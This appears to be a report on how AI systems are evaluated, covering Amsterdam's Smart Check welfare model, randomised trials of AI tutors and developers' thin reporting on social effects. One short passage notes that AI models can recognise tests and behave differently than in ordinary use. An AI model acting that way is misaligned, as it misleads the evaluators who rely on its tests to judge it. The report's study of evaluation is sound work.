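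An average can hide a problem like this. If 78% of the test cases also reflected urban signing, the avatar could score 94% overall by getting 99% of those right and only 76% of the others. Reporting the two groups separately would expose that gap. But the manager described the signing as technically correct and culturally foreign, and even a separate accuracy score for rural signing would miss that if urban signers had written the answer key. The team would need rural signers to judge the avatar.

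### How much of the study holds up?

Some of the figures don't match. Gans Combe reports that "14 of 18 organizations" questioned their own evaluation methods, although only 12 organisations took part. The 18 may be the people interviewed. The 34% satisfaction rate appears with 97% accuracy in one passage, while a 34% acceptance rate appears with 89% accuracy in another. The article also doesn't report how many users gave their views on the knowledge system or exactly what they were asked.

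A bigger problem is that the reported locations are inconsistent and may be wrong. Gans Combe places the avatar project in South Asia in most of the article but in Africa in a comparison of the four main projects. That comparison puts the other three in Europe, East Asia and South Asia. *Scaling Responsible AI Solutions* (Howson, 2024), the programme's own report, lists four projects that match these descriptions, and all four are Polish, including the avatar, whose developer is based in Warsaw. Gans Combe doesn't name the companies and may have studied other teams with similar products. If they are the same four, the differences between them are not evidence of how East Asian, South Asian or African organisations evaluate AI.

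The scores for the 450 documented cases measure how prominently topics such as privacy featured in an organisation's documents, so they can't show how well the organisation handled those topics. A high privacy score could mean that a company protects its users' data well, or that European law requires it to write about privacy.

Even with consistent figures, the study couldn't show that the five principles improve AI systems. The organisations had volunteered for a programme on responsible AI, and according to Howson the organisers favoured applicants whose work was already grounded in its principles. The study had no comparison group of similar organisations without mentors, and it lasted eight months, too short to see most long-term effects. Gans Combe acknowledges the possible selection bias and the short timeframe, and argues for adaptive experiments over traditional randomised trials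 in future research. Gans Combe was one of the programme's mentors and, by Howson's account, advised three of the four Polish teams, so the study may partly assess its author's own advice.

Gans Combe still offers reasonable suggestions and some examples of problems that accuracy scores can miss. People may abandon an accurate system even if the 34% figure isn't exact. The growth in criteria is weaker evidence, because an organisation can track nine criteria and still do badly on all of them. Gans Combe doesn't report whether satisfaction with the knowledge system rose after the changes.

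Howson describes a team in New Delhi that had built a system to read eye scans for signs of glaucoma risk. The team's mentors were satisfied with the system's accuracy and the data behind it, but asked who would follow up patients it flagged as at risk and how it would reach the communities that needed it. The system was cheap, but it depended on scanners that are expensive and hard to move. The team drew up a referral procedure and a way to send results to distant specialists, but neither would provide village clinics with scanners.

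For the sign-language avatar, the mentors focused on privacy. Charities had supplied many of the best training videos, often without proper agreements from the people in them. The developer planned to extract only the joints and lines of each signer's body, and to standardise features such as facial geometry. This could protect the signers, but facial expressions carry meaning in sign language, so the developer would need deaf people to check that the avatar was still easy to understand. Howson's examples are mostly plans made during a few months of mentoring, and don't show what happened to patients or signers afterwards.

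### Amsterdam builds a model to screen welfare applications

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigating. Caseworkers already chose which applications to investigate, but more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Investigations can be hard on applicants, because officials may demand bank records or visit their homes unannounced.

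Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city hoped to keep people out of debt more than to catch fraudsters, because anyone who receives too much social assistance has to pay it back. City officials projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

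They also knew how badly such a project could go. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and sent those scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model that let staff inspect how it calculated scores. It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of whom approved.

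The evidence about Smart Check is unusually good because the city let outsiders examine the system. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how officials gave journalists the code and documents. The officials couldn't legally share applicants' records, so they ran the journalists' tests on those records themselves. But this meant the journalists had to trust the city's totals, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own results.

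### Four measures of fairness

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged applications again to see which flags were right, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures of fairness for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
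| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants according to the first three measures and Dutch applicants according to the last. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

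Under this choice, the city could meet its goal and still wrongly flag a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants who didn't need investigating. The figures imply that staff thought 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants needed investigating. If the city had met its goal exactly, with 15% of each group wrongly flagged, those mistakes would have fallen on the remaining 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants. An applicant who didn't need investigating would then have had a 28% chance of being flagged if Dutch and a 37% chance if non-Dutch. The staff's judgements could also have been biased, which none of the four measures would reveal.

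The original model did not meet the city's goal. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

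To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave cases that had needed investigating less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. For cases that hadn't needed investigating, they did the reverse. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

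The City of Amsterdam said in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, that Smart Check chose cases better than city staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

### The welfare recipients object

The city also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates. Officials presented the plan in autumn 2021 and held two more meetings. The council's comments led them to drop age and other characteristics.

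But the council opposed the whole project. In March 2022, two months before the city's own tests found that the model was biased, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate.

The city also used the word "proportionality", but meant something different. It argued in the register that a more accurate model would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations, which a test could confirm or refute. The council objected to scoring every applicant because of what a few might have done, and a lower error rate would not have resolved that objection.

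Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that correcting the model for nationality might still leave it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also doubted that the city should use data about past behaviour to judge what people would do next.

Amsterdam went ahead with Smart Check, and its elected council learned about it only in March 2023, when the pilot was about to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

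### What the pilot found

From June to August 2023, the city used Smart Check on all incoming welfare applications, nearly 1,600 in total. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look.

Smart Check's bias had also reversed. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city hadn't checked for.

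The increase in investigations can be explained by the training data, in which more than half of the cases had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. Suppose a model catches 70% of the applications that need investigating and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. If half of all applications need investigating, 78% of its flags are right, but if only 7% do, that falls to 21%. In the second case, it flags about 24 applications in every 100. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city could have solved this by raising the score at which the model flagged an application, but found the change in bias harder to explain.

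Chance may partly explain the gap between men and women in wrongful flags. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%. That 2.2-percentage-point difference would have a margin of error of about 3.1 points. A longer pilot would have given a clearer answer, and the project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing and refinement.

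Accounts of the pilot also differ on how the city compared the model with its caseworkers. Pulitzer Center reports that both a person and the model would review each application. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' initial screening, so the city could compare its results only with caseworkers' past results. The city's register entry fits the second account better, since it describes staff checking the applications that the model had flagged.

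The city could have avoided this problem by letting caseworkers keep making the decisions while the model scored the same applications in the background. Staff could then have investigated a random sample of the applications that neither had flagged, to estimate how many errors both missed. No applicant would have faced an investigation because of the model alone. A background test wouldn't show how staff respond to the model's advice, but the city could have studied that later if the model had done well.

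In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. De Koning said the city couldn't be sure that the model wasn't discriminating. Groot Wassink later told the city council that it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that revealed "enormous bias".

### Did the evaluation work?

One view is that the evaluation worked. The city piloted its model in real conditions, found that it failed and stopped using it within months. Expert reviews and tests on past applications had all suggested the model would perform well, so without the pilot the city might have adopted it and investigated more people for no benefit. The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. With projected savings of €2.4 million a year, even a one-in-four chance of success would have made it a reasonable financial gamble.

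The other view is that the objections should have led the city to stop Smart Check in 2022. The people it was meant to help had asked the city to stop 20 months before it did, and some applicants in the pilot faced investigations they would otherwise have avoided. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the risk of discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" the council had opposed the pilot. IJmker also asked what else the money could have paid for, such as staff to contact people in person. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

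The pilot's failure doesn't prove that the council was right. Scoring every applicant would have been just as intrusive if Smart Check had worked, so the council would have had the same reason to object. The council correctly predicted that Smart Check would be biased, but caseworkers were biased too, and only testing could show which was worse. The city also didn't have to treat the council's opposition as decisive, because other residents pay for welfare and have a stake in how the city checks applications.

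The stronger criticism is that the city never properly answered the council's main question, which was whether to score welfare applicants at all. Officials could use the council's advice on which characteristics to include, but nobody had to respond to its view that the project should end. Elected politicians could have debated that question in 2022, before the city spent most of the money. If they had approved the project, they could have set limits in advance on wrongful investigations and differences between groups, to make clear when to stop.

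In January 2024 Amsterdam abolished the council, saying an evaluation had found that the arrangement wasn't working properly. The decision, published by the city government (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), doesn't mention Smart Check. The city promised a new system and said it would consult organisations representing welfare recipients in the meantime. The council had asked the city to stop the project, but a summary of Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), a July 2024 article about Smart Check, credits the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use.

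Caseworkers went back to screening applications, although the city's own analysis had found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. Officials promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, saw the return to caseworkers as another decision with its own biases. The city already had a method for measuring those biases and could have kept using it on caseworkers after abandoning the model.

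## Which features of AI make it hard to evaluate like a public programme?

Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, gave it a single purpose and decided which applications it scored. A school that adopts a general-purpose chatbot has much less control. The company behind the chatbot can change it at any time, pupils use it for many purposes, and many already use a similar one at home. These conditions make it harder to rely on the assumptions that evaluators of public programmes usually make.

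### The product changes during the study

A trial normally assumes that everyone in the treatment group receives the same thing from start to finish, but AI models change too fast for evaluators to rely on this. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of hard questions from many academic fields, the best score in the paper that introduced it in early 2025 was 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, though with the help of tools. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks that leading systems can complete half the time has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would increase almost elevenfold over a two-year trial.

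For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run experiments on how AI affects people's performance. While one was designing a cybersecurity study, what was supposedly the same model began refusing more requests, and the study's researchers could no longer get the earlier version.

When a company updates an AI product during a trial, the effect on the trial depends on who receives the update. If everyone in the treatment group gets it on the same day, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result is for a product that changed partway through. If only some people get it, the trial tests more than one version at the same time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the version for the length of the study. This avoids both problems if the company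 agrees, but the version may be obsolete by the time the results appear.

An evaluation of an AI product can still be useful after a newer model replaces the one tested. A finding that pupils learn little from an AI tutor will date quickly if the cause is wrong explanations, but it may still hold for a more accurate model if the cause is that pupils copy the tutor's answers. Evaluators should therefore record why a product succeeded or failed, as well as by how much.

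### One product, many purposes

A general chatbot has no single theory of change, whereas an AI tutor's can be short because the tutor has one purpose. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) reports that Miami-Dade's schools have given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students. The students might use it to practise algebra, write an essay or translate a letter for their parents, and each use has its own benefits and risks.

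An average can hide these differences. Suppose 30% of students practise maths with the chatbot and gain 0.20 standard deviations, 20% copy its answers and lose 0.30, and the rest don't use it for maths. The average effect is zero, even though the chatbot changed how much half the students learned.

Results for one AI product may not apply to another either. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes studies of two AI tutors. One study found tentative evidence that a little practice with AI might help struggling middle schoolers with maths. The other found that an AI assistant made college students less engaged and hurt their grades.

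Measuring more outcomes makes false positives more likely. If a chatbot has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, testing each at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. Evaluators can reduce this risk by finding out what people use the chatbot for, choosing the two or three most important uses, and writing a theory of change for each before the trial. To collect this kind of information, Schwartz and Waters plan to ask large panels of people how they use AI products, repurpose them or give up on them.

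### The comparison group already uses AI

In a drug trial, patients in the control group can rarely get the drug. One of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected control groups to cheat much more in AI studies, since anyone with internet access can open a chatbot. *EEF launches three landmark studies*, an announcement by the Education Endowment Foundation, England's biggest funder of education research, cites a survey in which two-thirds of 13- to 18-year-olds used AI to support their literacy and learning.

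The Education Endowment Foundation allowed for this in a trial of Aila, an AI lesson planner, with 464 primary teachers. Teachers in the comparison group could use any AI tool except Aila. *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports that teachers with Aila spent two and a half hours a week on planning, 49 minutes less than the comparison group. That difference is the time Aila saved compared with teachers' usual planning, including any use of other AI tools.

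In an earlier trial, teachers with ChatGPT needed 69% of the time that a comparison group without any AI spent planning lessons. Teachers with Aila needed 76% of their own comparison group's time. This doesn't show that ChatGPT saves more time, because the two comparison groups had different tools.

The measured effect of AI shrinks as more of the comparison group uses it. Suppose AI raises test scores by 0.20 standard deviations for everyone who uses it. If 90% of the treatment group and 60% of the comparison group use it, their average scores will differ by 0.06 standard deviations. That is the right figure for a school deciding whether to buy licences for pupils who mostly have AI already, but it greatly understates the effect of using AI.

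People may also refuse to work without AI. In METR's second trial of coding tools (2026), between 30% and 50% of the 57 developers said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. It now considers the results an unreliable guide to how much AI helps.

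Surveys avoid this problem but have no comparison group. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew that developers in the first trial had overestimated how much AI helped. Epoch AI points out another weakness of time-saved estimates in an analysis of AI-assisted coding. Without AI, engineers would build less or build something different, rather than spend weeks writing everything the AI wrote.

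AI can also affect people who never use it. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* gives the example of teachers who put less effort into a topic because they think a tutoring app covers it. If an evaluator gives the app to randomly chosen pupils within each class, the teachers' reduced effort will affect pupils both with and without the app, and the trial could miss the harm. Assigning whole classes or schools avoids much of this problem, but it requires far more pupils.

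### How many classes a trial needs

The AI tutor trial needed about 15.7/*d*² pupils per group. That figure comes from the formula for trials that assign individuals:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. An effect of 0.1 would be respectable for a school programme, and detecting it takes 1,568 people per group.

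Pupils in the same class share a teacher, so their results tend to be similar and each extra pupil adds less information. The *intra-class correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With *m* pupils in each class, the sample must be 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as large. For classes of 25 and a ρ of 0.15, that is 4.6 times as large, so each group needs about 7,200 pupils, or 290 classes.

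Earlier test scores can reduce this number. If they explain half of the variation both within and between classes, the trial needs half as many classes. A stricter standard of proof increases the number. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. This replaces 1.96 in the formula with 2.81 and, without earlier scores, raises the requirement to about 490 classes per group.

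Most AI experiments are much smaller. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews had a median of 110 participants. A study of that size, split into two equal groups, can reliably detect only effects of about 0.53 standard deviations or more.

Even large programmes may struggle to test many products. *AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession* (Leaton Gray, 2026) describes England's £24 million EdTech Testbed, which will involve more than 1,000 schools and colleges. If each provided one class and the evaluators used earlier test scores, 1,000 classes would allow about three trials that could detect an effect of 0.1.

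### Effects that take years

Leaton Gray also doubts that product trials can answer the most important question: what happens to children's development when they no longer need to do a task themselves. There is little evidence on this so far. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found that causal studies focused on short-term outcomes, and some consisted of a single 20-minute session. According to IDinsight (2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI also noted that almost nobody had studied AI's long-term effects.

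The Education Endowment Foundation's three new trials, planned for 2027, will measure what pupils learn and remember. In one, pupils will take a test without AI one or two weeks after a revision session, and in another, pupils will take a test after about three weeks. These tests should show whether pupils learned the material or only produced good answers with help, but not how years of using AI affect them.

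Evaluators can follow up for longer, but they may lose the comparison group. If pupils in that group start using AI when the trial ends, a study five years later will compare early users with late ones. Changes in institutions can take even longer to appear. A law firm that gives its junior lawyers' work to AI may discover only after a decade that it has too few experienced lawyers. An evaluator could look for earlier signs, such as whether junior lawyers can still spot a mistake in a contract without AI, but would have to check that these signs predict the later problem.

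### When people and models recognise a test

People often behave differently when researchers are studying them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that several developers in METR's first trial said taking part sometimes led them to overuse AI unproductively. Participants' expectations about AI can also affect the results. Drug trials control for expectations with a placebo, but people generally know when they are using a chatbot. An evaluator can hide which of two chatbots someone is using, but that only compares the chatbots with each other, not with having no chatbot.

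AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. Public programmes can have the same problem with staff, who may act differently when an inspector visits, but not with materials such as textbooks. Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests closely resemble real use and by checking samples of real conversations.

### Which obstacles are new?

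Paskov and colleagues rated nine obstacles to AI trials by how much they depend on the nature of language models.

| Rating | Obstacles |
|---|---|
| Specific to language models | The model changes during the study |
| Known before, but the usual remedies fall short | Choosing a comparison group; differences in people's skill with AI; spillovers and use of AI by the comparison group; participants' expectations |
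| Known before, and the usual remedies mostly work | Designing realistic tasks; recruiting the right people; incomplete reporting; applying results to later models |

These ratings are judgements, and evaluators knew before AI that programmes can change. Developmental evaluation exists to assess programmes that do. The organisers of the Rajasthan project cut the number of computer-lab assistants in its third year, but they made that decision themselves and could check its effects. By contrast, a school may never learn that a company has changed the model behind its AI tutor.

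Difficulties with delivery predate AI. IDinsight gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a cheap solution of salt and sugar for people with diarrhoea. The treatment worked, but clinics preferred intravenous drips and distribution was poor. It succeeded after health programmes trained mothers and community health workers to prepare it. An AI tool that accurately identifies high-risk pregnancies could similarly fail if hospitals had no room for the women it flagged.

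### Should evaluators still run randomised trials?

Alicea and McCormick (2026) argue in *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up* that randomised trials assume a stable product, but most early AI tools are still changing. A state choosing a tool today can't wait years for evidence about a version that will no longer exist by then. They would start with *implementation R&D*, quick rounds of testing and improvement in real schools. For example, one ongoing study compares a standard AI coach for teachers with a version that emphasises student-centred teaching. Large trials would come later, once the product was stable and early results looked good.

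Other researchers prefer designs that adapt as results come in. Abrol and colleagues mention the *multi-armed bandit*, which gradually sends more users to whichever version is doing best. It is better suited to outcomes that appear quickly, such as whether users return, than to end-of-year exam results. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) describes trials as often too slow and rigid for medical models that keep learning, and proposes comparing patients just above and just below the risk score at which they qualify for treatment.

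*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and rejects formal hypothesis tests for studies of how AI improves people's skills. It argues that these studies should instead describe how AI changes people's behaviour, because regulators and designers don't currently need the studies to give a yes-or-no answer.

*Principles and Guidelines*, however, argues that decisions about deployment and policy require causal evidence. If the keenest teachers adopt AI first, their pupils may do better even if the AI doesn't help. Schools already have plenty of weaker evidence. *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) reports that a pilot backed by England's education department found most companies' claims about their products "impossible to substantiate".

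Trials of AI are also feasible. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Stanford's AI Hub for Education, 2026), a November update of the review by Fesler and colleagues, counted 52 papers with causal evidence, up from 20 in March.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Alicea and McCormick say implementation R&D is no substitute for randomised trials. Doing that R&D first makes sense for a tool that pupils can't log into or teachers don't use. But an AI product may never become stable, so waiting for stability could postpone the trial forever. Comparing two versions of an AI tool also can't show whether pupils would learn more without it. New York City and Los Angeles have recently moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms, and a decision like that depends on a comparison with no AI, or at least with much less of it.

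### Designs that can cope with change

Evaluators can test a way of using AI instead of a particular version. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, point out that a product's model and interface may change quickly while its teaching purpose, such as helping pupils find their own mistakes, stays the same. One of the Education Endowment Foundation's new trials, in up to 63 schools, will compare three ways of revising: without AI, with a standard chatbot (Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini), and with the chatbot's guided mode. If guided use helps with both products, it is more likely to help with their next versions. But a future standard mode might guide pupils just as well, removing the advantage, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison from time to time.

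A staggered rollout suits a district that can't introduce AI everywhere at once. The district draws lots for the order, because managers might otherwise start with the schools most eager to use it. Evaluators then compare schools that have the AI with those still waiting. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noted that companies often launch products in phases anyway, so a study needn't add much cost.

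Model updates complicate this design too. If the company improves its model in June, schools that start in September will begin with a better product than those that started in January. Evaluators should therefore compare schools with and without the AI on the same date. Once the last school joins, there is no comparison group left, so evaluators can't use a one-year rollout to measure effects that take five years to appear.

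Harrison and colleagues favour short randomised trials that teachers run themselves and repeat as the product changes. They tested Medly, an AI tutor, on pupils revising science in English secondary schools. For four weeks, pupils spent about 30 minutes a week revising either with Medly or with other resources of their choice. On a test marked out of 35, the Medly group then averaged 13.95 and the other group 11.39 after adjustment for earlier scores, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations.

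The result is promising, but 285 of the 929 pupils did not take the final test, and more of them dropped out of the comparison group than the Medly group. Medly paid for the study. An AI system marked the answers before teachers checked them, and no later test measured how much pupils remembered.

The trial's standard error was about 0.077, too large to detect an effect of 0.1 reliably. Pooling five trials of this size would be enough if every version of Medly had the same effect. If the true effects varied between versions with a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting an average effect of 0.1 would take about 13 trials, and by then the average might include several versions that nobody used any more.

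Continuous monitoring can pick up changes that happen between trials. Schwartz and Waters compare it to epidemiology and to tracking the safety of medicines after they go on sale. A school could record how often pupils ask its AI tutor for complete answers. If the share of such requests jumped from 20% to 35% in the week after an update, it would have good reason to contact the company. A gradual rise over a term would be harder to interpret, because the cause could be harder homework or approaching exams.

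The company could find out whether an update was responsible by keeping a random 5% of users on the old version for a few weeks. This would measure the effect of the update, though not the effect of having an AI tutor at all. It would be wrong to withhold an update that fixed dangerous advice.

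## Why do few AI evaluations include social evidence?

Most of what developers publish about their models contains little on social effects, even though evaluators have workable ways to study how AI affects people, including when the product keeps changing. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers released with new models and 248 later sources, mostly studies and leaderboards by outsiders. They looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, differences in performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

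The researchers scored each topic from 0, for no mention, to 3, for enough detail to understand the evaluation. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers collected the evaluations. They found outside studies by searching for these topics, so nearly every study covered at least one, but they included developers' reports even if they covered none. Outsiders also mostly study popular American and Chinese models, which leaves many others unexamined.

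Developers have been reporting less over time. The table gives average scores, recalculated from the study's quarterly figures, for the reports they released with new models.

| Topic | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | January–September 2025 (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Bias | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
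| All seven topics | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Some of the decline could come from new developers who never reported much, but individual companies also cut back. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, then mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The overall average recovered to 0.66 in the last quarter, although environmental reporting stayed close to zero.

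Readers could learn little about what happens to users even from a perfect score, because the study left out effects that depend on how people use a model, such as changes in trust, inequality or jobs. It also recorded whether developers reported an evaluation and in how much detail, but did not assess the evaluation's quality.

Technical results are often hard to check too. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), from a related project, collected results for nearly 50,000 pairings of a model with a benchmark and found that 98.2% of the pairings had results from only one party. For 180 pairings, both the developer and an outsider had published a result. The developers had supplied none of the basic details needed to rerun those tests, and the outsiders had supplied about a sixth of those details.

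### Permission to test

Some buyers nearly agree to contracts that forbid them to evaluate what they buy. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent American law school that was about to become one of the first to license a new generative AI product, under a contract that prohibited any "test or review" of it. Although the school had experts on AI governance and a standing AI committee, it got the clause removed only in last-minute negotiations. The clause may have been standard wording that the company would readily have dropped for anyone who objected, but some buyers might not notice it.

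Outsiders who are free to test a model can ask it thousands of questions about men and women, but they can't find out how much energy its training used or what the people who labelled its data earned. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that some computing providers won't even reveal a data centre's zip code, which makes it hard to estimate the environmental impact of its power use.

The public may learn little even when companies let outside evaluators in. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers' documents often mention outside evaluators without naming them or explaining their methods. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a company that helps write the summary of an evaluation may also want to leave out a near miss because nobody was hurt. In a better precedent, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for a report on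 risks from their AI and let it publish without their approval. Social researchers would need a different kind of access. To study over-reliance, for example, they would want records of real conversations, which companies have legitimate privacy reasons to protect.

### What testing costs

Benchmarks have become more expensive, which weakens the common assumption that they are cheap and studies of people are expensive. Most benchmarks used to be lists of questions, but many now test agents, which carry out long tasks step by step, and every step costs money. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models once through nine benchmarks. Running each test eight times, to see how consistent the agents are, would cost about $320,000.

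The table compares some benchmark costs with what researchers paid participants in three of the studies covered earlier. The lowest benchmark cost comes from *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025). The participant totals are calculated from published pay rates, and the METR total assumes about two hours per task.

| Evaluation | What the money paid for | Approximate cost |
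|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions | One run on an inexpensive model | $0.57 |
| PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce research papers | One run, including marking | $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks, once each | $40,000 |
| Workshops on AI images with three communities | 27 participants | £835 |
| Oxford experiment on medical advice | 2,400 answers | £5,400 |
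| METR's first trial of coding tools | 16 developers | $74,000 |

The Oxford researchers paid their participants less in total than one PaperBench run costs. These totals omit researchers' salaries, which are probably the largest cost of a study with people, but they show that a well-funded AI company could afford to pay participants.

A bigger reason is that benchmarks are easier to reuse. Once someone has written a benchmark, anyone can run it on the next model, whereas researchers who have studied one chatbot in one hospital have to start almost from scratch elsewhere. Studies of people also take longer. The Oxford results appeared more than a year after data collection ended.

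High costs also affect who does the technical testing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that benchmarking has become prohibitively expensive for independent and academic evaluators, and that this has helped private testing firms grow. These firms publish some of their results and keep other information private.

### Who gains from the evidence

Good benchmark scores are worth money to developers. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* observes that a model's reputation can depend on its test scores. Buyers like scores too, because scores let them compare ten products in an afternoon without paying for any tests.

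Social findings are less useful for selling a product. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people involved in developing models, and one said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies don't report on the environment because they don't want to look bad. Developers and outsiders cover sensitive content more consistently than any other social topic, and interviewees linked this to reputation too, because companies fear embarrassment when a chatbot produces something offensive. Ten people are too few to represent the industry, but their account fits the pattern in the reports.

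The people who would benefit most from social evidence often can't justify paying for it alone. Suppose a trial of an AI tutor costs $300,000 and would save each of 1,000 schools $2,000 by steering them away from a poor product. Together the schools would save $2 million, but no single school would spend $300,000 to save $2,000. The tutor's maker could pay for the trial, as Medly's maker did, but would have a reason to avoid it if it expected a bad result. Charities, universities and governments therefore pay for much of this work.

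### Engineers and social scientists

Combining the two kinds of evidence also requires people from different disciplines to work together. Schwartz and colleagues describe a communication divide between computing and other disciplines, and say AI practitioners have difficulty defining real-world concepts clearly. Statisticians use "bias" to mean any systematic error, for example, while sociologists often use it to mean unfair treatment of a group. Members of a team that agrees to "test for bias" could therefore measure different things for months before noticing.

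The divide also affects how companies use the evidence they have. According to Schwartz and colleagues, many organisations lack the skills to turn user reviews and complaints into product changes. An engineer can act immediately on a finding that a system fails 12% of date questions, but if patients say they find it cold, someone must first work out what they mean and which part of the system causes it.

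A shortage of skills is a weaker excuse for the largest technology companies. Ho and colleagues point out that these firms have spent two decades hiring economists and running randomised experiments on details as small as the colour of a button. They could use the same staff and software to find out whether an AI assistant helps people.

Public bodies have a more serious shortage of evaluation staff. Fewer than five of the US Treasury's more than 100,000 employees work full-time on evaluation. A commission recommended letting federal agencies spend a small fraction of programme budgets on evaluation, but Congress left that out of the Evidence Act, the 2018 law that requires agencies to plan evaluations.

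### What governments require

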